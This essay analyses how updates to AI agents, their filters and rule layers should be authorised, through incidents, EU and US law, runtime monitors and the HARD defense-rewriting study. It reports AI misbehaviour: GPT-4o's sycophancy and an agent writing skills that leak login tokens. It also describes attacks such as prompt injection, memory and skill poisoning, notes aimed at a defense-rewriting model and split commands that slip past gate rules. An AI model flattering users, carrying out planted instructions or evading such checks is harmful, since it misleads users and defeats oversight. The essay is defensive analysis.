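Suppose the invoice agent writes 40 notes a day. If the hash covers memory, each note invalidates the agent's credentials, and somebody has to approve the agent 40 times a day so it can keep paying bills. That person would soon stop reading the notes. The hash doesn't show which notes deserve attention, because every change produces an unrelated number. "Invoice 1182 paid on Tuesday" alters the hash as thoroughly as "this supplier confirmed its new account, no need to ask again". Surapani and colleagues recognize that software would have to hash natural-language content "meaningfully", but they don't explain how.

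Leaving memory out avoids the interruptions but gives up the protection. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) proves that an agent's identity hash stays the same after any number of learning steps. The proof is easy because the hash covers only a frozen list of fields that the learning steps cannot write to. An invoice agent built this way would have the same hash before and after it learned to skip a confirmation.

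Zhou defends the exclusion by arguing that tools determine which actions are possible, while memory and conversation determine which ones the agent chooses. This distinction is sensible if every possible action is fairly harmless, but the invoice agent uses the same tool to pay the wrong account as to pay the right one. Requiring approval for learned procedures but not for records would not solve this problem, because the note about the supplier reads like a record.

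### Genuine updates with bad effects

Neither a valid signature nor a matching hash is evidence of how an approved update will behave. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and the Uptane standard excludes malware inside a trusted package from its scope.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its Falcon sensor, a program that watches computers for attacks, and crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows machines around the world, according to Microsoft. The update was a channel file, which contains detection patterns much like the rules analysts write for an agent. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor accepts such files only from a server whose certificate it recognizes, then compares each file's SHA-256 hash with one from the same source. CrowdStrike does not call these checks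 a signature, but they serve much the same purpose. Neither would have blocked the faulty file, because it came from CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern the company had introduced in February. It had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The tests and the first patterns all had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts any value, so the sensor never read that field. One of the new patterns in July required a specific value there. An automated validator passed the file because it was also written for 21 inputs. The sensor then read past the end of its list and crashed Windows, because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

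CrowdStrike had authorized this update through its ordinary process. That process lacked several safeguards, including a test with a specific value in the 21st field, a check that the list was long enough, and a staged rollout, which would have confined the crashes to a few machines. Requiring three of five signatures would probably have made no difference, because every signer would have seen that the validator had passed the file. CrowdStrike added the check on the list's length six days later and has since given customers more control over when and where they install such content.

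Microsoft's certification did not cover the file either. CrowdStrike submits each new version of the sensor to a Microsoft program, which tests it with the channel files current at the time. Later channel files reach customers without a new certificate because CrowdStrike calls them "configuration data", not code. A company relies on the same distinction if it reviews new versions of its agent's software but lets anyone on the team edit the agent's prompts and rules.

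In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with a fault that was harder to notice than a crash because users seemed to like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

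OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Results from its standard tests and from a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable results and launched the update, which it later described as "the wrong call".

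The company had the right to authorize the update and did so after a review and a small trial. The trial missed the fault because it measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases people. The invoice filter that stops flagging changed account numbers could pass a trial for much the same reason.

The rollout started on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it edited the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the trial results look good.

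### Changes without a valid decision behind them

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the instructions that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, follows on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement the next day, xAI called the change an unauthorized modification that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had circumvented the company's existing review process for changes to the instructions. The statement did not name the person.

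xAI therefore had a rule about who could approve a change, but it had not enforced the rule well enough where the change took effect. If Grok's servers had refused any instructions without valid signatures from two people, one employee could not have changed them alone. xAI promised further checks to stop employees from editing the instructions without review, as well as round-the-clock monitoring. It also began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This offers some of the benefit of a transparency log, but readers cannot verify that the published text is the text Grok is running.

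Signatures would have been less help to Amazon in July 2025, because the harmful text went out in an official release. Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent that programmers can add to the VS Code editor. An outsider added an instruction to the extension's public source code for the agent to wipe the user's computer to a near-factory state and delete cloud resources. In its security bulletin, Amazon blamed an access token in its build system's settings that had excessive permissions. The release process then automatically included the change in version 1.84.0. Amazon reported that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from working, and it withdrew the version and issued a replacement.

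The instruction reached users as part of an approved update, although nobody with the authority to approve it had decided to ship it. A signature on version 1.84.0 would have correctly confirmed that the release came from Amazon. But when a program signs whatever the source code contains, its signature is only as trustworthy as the controls on who can edit that code. Amazon needed a token with narrower permissions and a person to review the change before release.

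In a comparable case, on February 17, 2026, an outsider used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line program for Cline, another coding agent. For about eight hours, people who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. According to Cline's security advisory, the rest of the package matched the previous release. The attacker needed only one token, so the signing threshold was in effect one.

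About a week earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described how prompt injection could expose Cline's publishing credentials. Cline used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, and an attacker could write instructions for it in a report's title. The agent had no authority to approve releases, but it could have helped an outsider publish one. Cline responded by moving to releases that the package registry can trace to Cline's own build process. This makes a stolen token less useful, but it would not have stopped the Amazon release, which came from Amazon's own build process.

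## Whom does the law hold responsible for an update?

A signature can identify the company that released an update, but liability for damage from a faulty update depends on the law. Suppose the accounts department buys its mail filter from a vendor. Every Sunday night the filter retrains itself on the past week's mail, and on Monday the vendor's server offers the new version to every customer. Nobody reviews it. The vendor wrote the retraining program, the customers' mail supplied the examples, and attackers may have written some of that mail.

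Much of the European law that could cover this filter has passed but does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The main start dates are now as follows.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software, as applied in the EU | July 2022 for new vehicle types, July 2024 for all new vehicles |
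| US change control plans for medical devices | December 2022 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report attacks | September 11, 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties | December 11, 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

### The manufacturer's duty to supply security updates

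The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. It places the main duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets the product under its own name, even if another firm wrote it. Here the manufacturer is the vendor. These duties do not apply to a company that builds a filter only for itself, because it has not supplied the filter to the market.

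The manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities "without delay", including by supplying security updates, for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The updates are free unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Each update must stay available for at least ten years. A filter that retrains weekly would produce about 260 versions in five years. If each counts as a security update, the manufacturer has to keep them all available, even though customers' updaters should reject the old ones.

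The product must install security updates automatically by default where this is appropriate. It must also notify users of updates, let them postpone installation and give them an easy way to opt out. The Act's preamble adds that users should be able to approve the download and installation as a final step. The preamble also exempts components meant for other products, and products whose users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, such as some used in professional networks. The accounts department's filter may fall under this exemption. The vendor would then have to offer Monday's version but would not have to install it by default.

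The Act also requires products to protect programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". Customers therefore have some power to refuse or delay an update, but they may not know enough to use it well. The vendor must send an advisory message with each security update and publish a description of any vulnerability it has fixed. But retraining may help an agent catch more attacks without fixing a specific vulnerability, so the vendor may have none to describe.

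Manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from functionality updates "where technically feasible", so that nobody has to accept new features to get a fix. A programmer can usually put a patch and a new button in different releases. But retraining the filter to find hidden text better may also make it more likely to block a genuine supplier, and these effects are hard to separate because they come from the same change in its weights. The Act does not define technical feasibility, so the vendor could plausibly argue that a combined update is lawful.

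### Reports, faults and new products

The reporting duty already applies. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users.

These deadlines suit a flaw that somebody can identify, but a filter makes statistical errors. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and does not settle whether each attack the filter misses counts as a vulnerability or as part of a known error rate. It is also unclear how the requirement to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities applies to a vendor that has measured its filter's error rate and so knows that some attacks will get through.

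An update can also change a product so much that the law treats it as a new one. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a substantial modification is a change after sale that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The preamble exempts a security update that is "designed to decrease" risk and does not change the product's intended purpose, even if it changes how the product performs. But the preamble also treats an update as substantial if it has increased the level of risk. A poisoned retraining run would fit both descriptions if the vendor meant it to reduce risk but it trained the filter to treat an attacker's phrase as safe. The preamble does not specify which description prevails.

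The European Commission published guidance on the term in July 2026. The guidance is non-binding and includes 67 practical examples, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had worried that ordinary fixes would bring heavy compliance work. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Coalition welcomed the final version for reducing that risk.

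Responsibility can pass to another company when it modifies a product. According to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the earlier draft guidance, whoever makes or commissions a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer. If the accounts department's company turned the filter into a tool that also approved invoices, and sold it to other firms, it would probably take on the manufacturer's duties for that tool.

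Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but firewalls and intrusion detection and prevention systems need an outside assessor. The manufacturer should tell the assessor about any change that might be substantial. The Act's list does not mention filters for language models. If such a filter counts as an intrusion prevention system, an outside assessor will examine it before sale and may hear about some of its updates. Otherwise, the manufacturer can certify the filter, and decide which updates are substantial, on its own responsibility.

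None of these duties requires anyone to repay the $88,000 if the filter lets a fraudulent invoice through. The preamble says a manufacturer may be liable, regardless of fault, for damage caused by a lack of security updates. That liability comes from a separate directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive lets individuals claim compensation for harm such as injury or damage to private property. A company that pays the wrong account would usually have to rely on its contract with the vendor to recover the money.

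### When an update creates a new AI system

Paying suppliers is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act's rules on modification would probably not apply to the invoice agent. Recruitment is on the list. Suppose another company uses the same filter to protect an agent that ranks job applicants, some of whom hide instructions in their CVs for the model to rank them first.

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against requirements such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. For a recruitment system, the provider does this without an outside body.

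CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that a later change requires a new assessment if it is a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the modified system as a new one. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, the system needs a new assessment even if the current deployer simply keeps using it.

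As an exception, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the provider must have assessed the changes. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

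Nobody can determine next March's filter in advance, because its weights will depend on mail that has not been written yet. But the provider can specify how retraining works, which data it uses and how far the results may move. CERRE interprets the exemption this way, allowing learning to change performance within the limits set in the original risk assessment. The weekly retraining would then need no new assessment as long as the filter's error rates stayed within those limits. If the filter began deleting much more text from CVs written in Arabic than from other CVs, the exemption might no longer apply.

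The Act does not state how exact the limits must be. CERRE finds it unclear whether even routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind counts as a substantial modification if accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. It also lists replacing guardrails and reconfiguring filters among the changes that could affect compliance. A working group of companies preparing for the Act calls the definition of substantial modification vague in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*.

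The exemption does not remove the other duties on learning systems. Article 15 requires providers to take appropriate measures against data poisoning and to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The CV filter could easily create such a feedback loop. If it wrongly deletes a passage, the recruiter never sees it and cannot report the mistake, so the next training run may treat the deletion as correct. The provider could interrupt the loop by having a person check a random sample of deleted text.

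### Who becomes the provider

In the recruitment case, the agent's provider is responsible for the whole system, including the filter it bought. It must have a written agreement with the filter's vendor covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Third parties that release tools to the public under a free and open-source license are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

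Suppose the vendor then sends out a retrained filter that makes a substantial change beyond what the provider planned. Under the Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this rule could make the vendor responsible for an entire recruitment agent because of one filter update. The Digital Omnibus keeps the rule that the original provider then stops being the system's provider. It also specifies the help the original provider owes the new provider, including technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, and makes refusal punishable by fines.

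These rules depend on somebody noticing the change. CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require a third party to tell the original provider about a modification. The vendor might not know that a customer uses its filter in recruitment, and the agent's provider might not know that the filter has changed.

Agents already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are also exempt until their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The AI Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This is a problem for providers of older agents whose filters were already retraining themselves, because those agents may never have had a conformity assessment in which the provider could have planned the changes. A cautious provider might stop the retraining to keep the exemption,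 even if that left the agent easier to attack.

### Agents that the rules fit poorly

Checking each component separately can miss a fault in how the components work together. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of an operation, and two others use its score to suggest anesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds after surgery. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan made in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range their providers tested. No system has had a substantial modification, yet patients may be at greater risk. A retrained filter could cause the same problem by passing the agent a kind of text the old filter always removed.

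The Act is also unclear about staged rollouts. A provider that gives a retrained filter to 5% of users may be testing a new version, or may already have deployed a modified system. CERRE points out that if the system is high-risk, deploying a modified version could require a new conformity assessment. The provider might then have to finish the assessment before running the trial meant to supply some of the evidence for it.

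General-purpose agents usually have no conformity assessment to compare a change against. Their purposes can also shift without anyone deciding on a new use. For example, an agent told to clear a company's inbox might start sorting job applications it finds there. CERRE considers the rule on changed purposes "not well-suited" to such behavior and asks the Commission for guidance on whether the agent's provider or the organization using it should be held responsible.

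### A plan that a regulator reads in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets companies plan changes before making them, but it reviews the plan. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a medical device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The device must be safe and effective without those changes.

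The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- A description of the modifications: the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and on all devices or only some.
- A modification protocol: how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test its performance against set criteria, and install the update.
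- An impact assessment: the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and how the protocol controls the risks.

Changes that take the device outside its intended use are not suitable for a plan. If the manufacturer makes a change that the plan doesn't cover, or departs from the protocol, it may need to submit a new application before selling the changed device.

Suppose the weekly filter protects software that reads patients' notes for signs of stroke. FDA guidance generally requires no new application for a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, provided it has no other effect on the device. A retrained filter may not meet that condition, because it could also delete text the software needs, such as the sentence about a patient's slurred speech. A careful manufacturer would therefore put the retraining in its plan, require each new version to pass a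 test on notes not used in training, and keep the old filter if the new one failed. The manufacturer is responsible for the device whichever filter it uses, even if it bought the filter from a vendor.

### Certifying the organization that makes the updates

UN Regulation 156 focuses more on the carmaker's procedures than on a list of future changes. A carmaker must have a software update management system, which is a set of documented procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. A national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, examines the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

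The procedures must identify which software is on which vehicles, check that an update is compatible with them, and protect it from tampering. For every update, the carmaker must determine whether it affects any characteristic covered by the vehicle's type approval, the official permission to sell that model. An update to the music player usually would not, so the carmaker can release it and keep a record. If a braking update does affect the approval, the carmaker must ask the authority for an extension or a new approval. The regulation also requires carmakers to tell users about updates. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

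If the weekly filter protected a car's voice assistant, the carmaker would be responsible for it and would have to classify each new version every week. Most weeks, the carmaker might find that nothing relevant to type approval had changed. This would be less obvious if the assistant could also control the headlights. The authority examines how the carmaker makes these decisions, but ordinarily it would not see each new filter before drivers received it. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to EU vehicles that fall under these type-approval rules.

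### Frontier models in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires anyone to approve updates to a deployed AI agent. In early December 2026, Congress was still considering bills on the most capable models, known as frontier AI. A law requiring approval before release would cover later updates only if it treated an updated model as a new release. Even then, it might not cover updates to a separate filter, because retraining the filter does not change the frontier model.

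California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the update. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, so the weekly filter would almost certainly be far too small to qualify.

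### Advance approval: control or blank check?

Supporters of advance approval can point out that a filter updated weekly would otherwise need 52 assessments a year. If each took ten days, the next version would be ready before the assessors had finished with the last, and customers would run outdated filters in the meantime. A CERRE paper argues that too broad a definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems, and that routine updates should normally need no new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and such a rule would save companies like these work, though CERRE attributes the views to the author alone. The argument is still good for security updates, because making them expensive helps attackers.

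The objection to approving a retraining process is that the reviewer has not seen what it will produce. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider could describe its planned changes as "periodic retraining to improve detection", which would cover almost any later version of the filter. Under the AI Act's rules for recruitment, the provider would both write and assess this description. An FDA reviewer can send back a vague plan before the device goes on sale, while an EU market surveillance authority might not read the description until something had gone wrong.

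Attackers can also exploit the approval. If the plan allows the filter to learn from incoming mail, anyone who sends mail can influence a version that the company has already agreed to install. The attacker needs neither a signing key nor an employee's help.

Whether a plan limits such changes depends largely on what it compares each new version with. Suppose the filter catches 95% of a set of test attacks, and the plan lets that rate fall by up to 0.2 percentage points with each version. After 52 updates in a year, the rate could be down to 84.6%, even though every update followed the plan. If the plan also set a fixed minimum of 93%, it would rule out the eleventh such drop.

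CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to companies' work. In the example without a minimum, a yearly reassessment might not reveal the decline until the filter had been below 93% for nearly ten months. A fixed minimum would catch the decline sooner and could be checked automatically, so periodic reassessments are better used to check whether the tests are still the right ones. For example, a plan built on OpenAI's release tests would have let the sycophantic update through.

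The case for advance approval is therefore strong when the plan names the permitted changes, tests every version against a fixed standard on data that attackers cannot influence, and states who must stop the updates when a version fails. The FDA recommends much of this in its guidance. The AI Act could allow such a plan, but its wording could also allow one that permits nearly any change.

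## Can the part that defends be kept apart from the part that holds the values?

A plan for future changes would be easier to approve if engineers could build the agent so that only the planned parts can change. One proposal is to freeze the model that holds the values once someone has tested and approved it. A defensive layer of filters and rules around the model could still change as often as attacks require. The fixed limits would be stored where neither the model nor the defensive layer could change them.

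In the invoice agent, the model that reads the bills would keep the same weights all year, while the mail filter retrained every Sunday. A separate payment server would enforce the $5,000 limit. An approver could then accept Sunday's filter after a short review, because the server would cap the harm a bad filter could do. The proposal draws on two older designs, one from computer security and one from machine control.

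### A checkpoint outside the model

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, is the usual source for the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies Anderson's three requirements to AI agents. The monitor must check every action, be tamperproof, and be small enough for people to verify.

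*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which examines coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, argues that a rule in the agent's prompt cannot meet these requirements. The rule reaches the model in the same input as the malicious invoice, so the invoice can override it. Careful wording or training doesn't prevent this. The check must run outside the model, and it must also cover every route to an action. If a language model does the checking, it still reads text that the agent controls, so an attacker may be able to deceive it too.

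*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a working monitor that runs as a separate process between the model and its tools. Each tool call passes through four layers of rules, any of which can block it, and the agent cannot edit the rules.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor of this kind keeps an agent within its limits whatever the model proposes. The monitor applies a simple function to each event e:

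M(e, τ) = allow e if contract C admits it after the history τ; otherwise deny it

The history matters because an attacker could split an $88,000 fraud into 18 payments, each below $5,000. A contract that also caps the day's total would stop most of them. The proof assumes nothing about the model's behavior, so it holds even if an attacker has deceived the model or a developer has retrained it. But it assumes that every effect passes through the monitor and that the monitor reads each one correctly.

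The monitor can enforce only what it can observe. It can compare an amount with a cap, but it cannot determine whether the company owes the money. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor can only approximate where an instruction came from and cannot specify the user's intent in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block actions must therefore err toward blocking legitimate work or allowing attacks. *Kairos* proposes holding the effects of an agent's actions and checking them before they become final. This works well for changes to files, which can wait in a staging area, but a payment order cannot be reversed once the agent has sent it. The monitor must also notify the agent when it blocks a held payment, or the agent will continue as if it had paid the bill.

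### A simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers had a similar problem. A complex program may fly an aircraft better than a simple one, but engineers may be unable to prove that it is safe. Lui Sha and others developed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could use such programs anyway. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi wanted industrial systems that could change and still be dependable (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995).

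In a Simplex system, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a decision module monitors it. If the machine approaches an unsafe state, the module switches control to a simple safety controller that engineers have verified. Crenshaw (2008) describes this as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The same approach works for sorting a list. Any program can sort the list, and a second program then checks that every item is present and in order. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again.

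*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller performs a preset maneuver, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. The "complex controller" that it overrides can be a human pilot.

*S3A* (2012) uses Simplex against malware such as Stuxnet, which reprogrammed industrial controllers. The safety controller and decision module run on a separate chip from the complex controller. Engineers can safely upgrade the complex controller because the safety controller takes over if the new version misbehaves. *S3A* assumes that trusted engineers carry out updates only in person.

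The invoice agent has a natural safety controller, which holds the payment and asks a person. This may annoy a supplier, but it rarely loses money. The decision module is much harder to build because it has to recognize danger, and no sensor can measure an invoice's honesty the way an altimeter measures altitude. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can remove the need to verify the safety controller in advance. In one case study, F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. That proof is possible because a collision has an exact definition. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), on agents that propose changes to cloud systems, draws the same distinction between the procedure for admitting a change,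 which a gate can strictly enforce, and judgments about the change's meaning, which remain probabilistic.

A second copy of the agent's model would be a poor safety controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that identical copies share design faults, so engineers pair different kinds of algorithms.

### HARD: defenses rewritten from failed runs

Ruan and colleagues built a system called HARD, published in August 2026, that keeps the model frozen and lets another language model rewrite the defenses. They write the frozen model as M and the harness's two functions as φ (context construction, which builds the model's input) and ψ (action interpretation, which turns its output into an action and may block it or ask for confirmation). Leaving out some detail, each step of the agent's work is

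action = ψ(M(φ(task, history, memory, skills)))

HARD can rewrite one defense in each function. The policy is security guidance in plain language, which φ adds to the model's context. The gate is a list of patterns in ψ that block tool calls with certain names and arguments. HARD improves both in a loop:

1. The agent runs a set of attack tasks with its current defenses.
2. A judge model scores each run, and HARD collects the runs in which the attack succeeded.
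3. A router model assigns each failure to the policy or the gate, whichever is better placed to prevent it.
4. A rewriting model reads the failures in batches of eight and revises the defense.
5. The agent runs again with the new defenses.

No person approves any version in this loop. Ruan and colleagues then tested the final defenses on attacks that the rewriting model had not seen.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Attacks that succeeded against HARD |
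|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user's request | 15.4% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Something the agent reads, such as an email | 1.0% |
| Memory poisoning | An entry already in the agent's memory | 6.7% |
| Skill poisoning | An installed skill or tool | 10.2% |

Three handcrafted defenses let through between 13% and 66% of attacks, depending on the defense and the attack. HARD stopped more attacks without much loss of ordinary work, and the agent's success rate on harmless tasks was 91.9% to 95.0%. That test had only 25 tasks, which is too few to detect a small loss. A results table in the paper gives somewhat different attack rates from the main text, including 13.9% for memory poisoning, but HARD beats the handcrafted defenses on all four attacks with either set of figures.

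The invoice agent mostly faces indirect injection, where the 1.0% figure is less impressive because HARD stopped the attackers but the agent usually failed to complete the user's task. According to the same table, it completed 17.8% of user tasks during these attacks, compared with 24.2% with no added defense.

HARD's advantage also shrank when the attacks adapted. After an attacking model refined its prompts against a test agent's responses, 26.5% of direct injections succeeded against HARD, compared with 30.1% against the best handcrafted defense. Gate rules were especially poor at generalizing. In a test with attacks spread over several messages, a version of HARD that revised only the gate went from 0 to 97 rules in five rounds. The success rate fell from 36.6% to 23.2% for the attacks it learned from, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% for unseen attacks. In one case, none of the 18 gate rules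 then in force recognized an attack that stored "ba" and "sh" separately and then joined them to run bash, a program that executes commands.

A growing list of rules is also harder to check. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* warns that having a language model write the policy makes Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify the monitor harder to meet. HARD's gate is outside the model, as a reference monitor should be, but its policy is text in the prompt.

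### When attackers supply the failures

Ruan and colleagues assume that attackers cannot modify the model or the harness. This is reasonable in their experiments because the failures come from a benchmark. In a deployed agent, the failures would come from real attacks, so attackers could poison the harness much as they could poison a filter that learns from live mail.

The simplest way to exploit this would be to address the rewriting model directly. The record of a failed run contains the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which may repeat the attacker's text. An attacker could add a note to a fraudulent invoice for whoever reviews the failure, suggesting that an overly strict check on account numbers was the real cause.

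Attackers could also choose what the new rule blocks. If every fraudulent invoice imitates the layout of one honest supplier, the rewriting model may write a rule against that layout, which would block the supplier's real invoices too. HARD's prompts instruct the rewriting model to avoid rules based on details of a single case. That would help, but it may not stop an attacker who sends 50 invoices with the same layout.

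An attacker would find it harder to loosen a defense in the version of HARD that Ruan and colleagues tested, because it learned only from successful attacks. Their general definition of a failure also includes runs in which the agent did too little useful work. A company would probably want HARD to learn from these runs too, because otherwise complaints about blocked suppliers would have no effect. An attacker could then send harmless invoices that look like attacks, let the filter block them, and wait for HARD to relax the rule.

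Ruan and colleagues did not test poisoned failures. The closest evidence is about agents that learn skills from experience. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two popular open-source assistants, Hermes and OpenClaw, both running on GPT-5, a 2025 model. Hermes regularly reviews its recent conversations and writes new skills (small programs) without asking anyone. The researchers planted 40 attacks in the material Hermes learned from, and all 40 ended up in saved skills. In one case, a retrieved document led Hermes to write a program that checked login tokens and also sent each one to an outside address.

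By default, Hermes's security scanner does not check skills the agent writes for itself. When Lin and colleagues sent the same 40 attacks by a route the scanner did check, the scanner blocked one. OpenClaw stopped all 40 because it holds each proposed skill in a queue until the user consents. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the study counted an attack as stopped once it was in the queue and did not measure how many a busy user would have approved.

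### A filter also decides what the agent does

Even if no attacker interferes with the updates, the proposed separation is incomplete. In HARD's formula, M never changes, but each action also depends on φ and ψ. If a new mail filter deletes the sentence "we are disputing this bill", the frozen model will pay a bill it would previously have held, and the company will lose the money even though the model's values haven't changed.

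Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, measured such effects in several defenses that don't change the model's weights. One defense repeats the user's request after any outside text. With no attack present, it cut the score of Google's Gemma 4 12B on a tool-use benchmark from 57 to 33. On another benchmark, a filter called PromptGuard 2 cut the share of attacks that succeeded against the same model from 39.5% to 16.1%. But the share of users' tasks that the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%.

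HARD can have a similar effect. When Ruan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the rewriting model, the defenses it wrote cut the success rate of memory attacks from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the agent's score on users' tasks during those attacks fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. The agent still scored 94.9% on harmless tasks, so an approver who tested the new defenses only on those tasks would have accepted them.

HARD's policy is a particularly clear case of the defending part also holding values, because it consists of governing instructions. If it told the agent to "treat urgent requests from executives as authorized", it would change whom the agent serves as much as new weights could.

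A company could reduce this leak by allowing the defensive layer to refuse actions but not to add instructions or grant permissions. A faulty update then couldn't cause the agent to make a payment that the old version would have refused, provided the update kept every old refusal. But refusals can still influence outcomes. For example, a filter that blocks every electrician except one effectively determines which electrician the company hires.

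### Threats that depend on a judgment

Some security rules describe an action that is nearly always harmful, such as sending a password to a stranger. Others depend on who is asking and why, so whoever writes them has to decide whose interests count.

In an example from Ruan and colleagues, an attacker asked an agent to list programs that run with administrator rights, supposedly for a security audit. Such a list helps both honest administrators and intruders find weaknesses. After one failure, the gate got a rule that blocked the command. The policy, revised separately in response to the same failure, got an exemption for an "authorized defender". When the attacker tried again, the agent applied the exemption and ran the command. The exemption depended on the request's wording, and nobody had checked that the person was authorized.

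It was reasonable for the rewriting model to balance security against the needs of honest administrators. But whoever approved HARD to update technical defenses may not have meant to let it decide which people deserve an exception. The threat categories in Sangfor's self-updating guardrail raise the same problem.

The invoice agent would face such judgments too. Suppose an employee emails the accounts department to say that a director owns one of the suppliers, and asks it to hold that supplier's payments. The message looks like social engineering, because the sender has no authority and is trying to interfere with payments, but it may be an honest report of fraud. A rule that deletes such messages as attacks would protect the director, and the security analyst tuning the filter might not realize they had made that choice.

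### What security training does to the rest of a model

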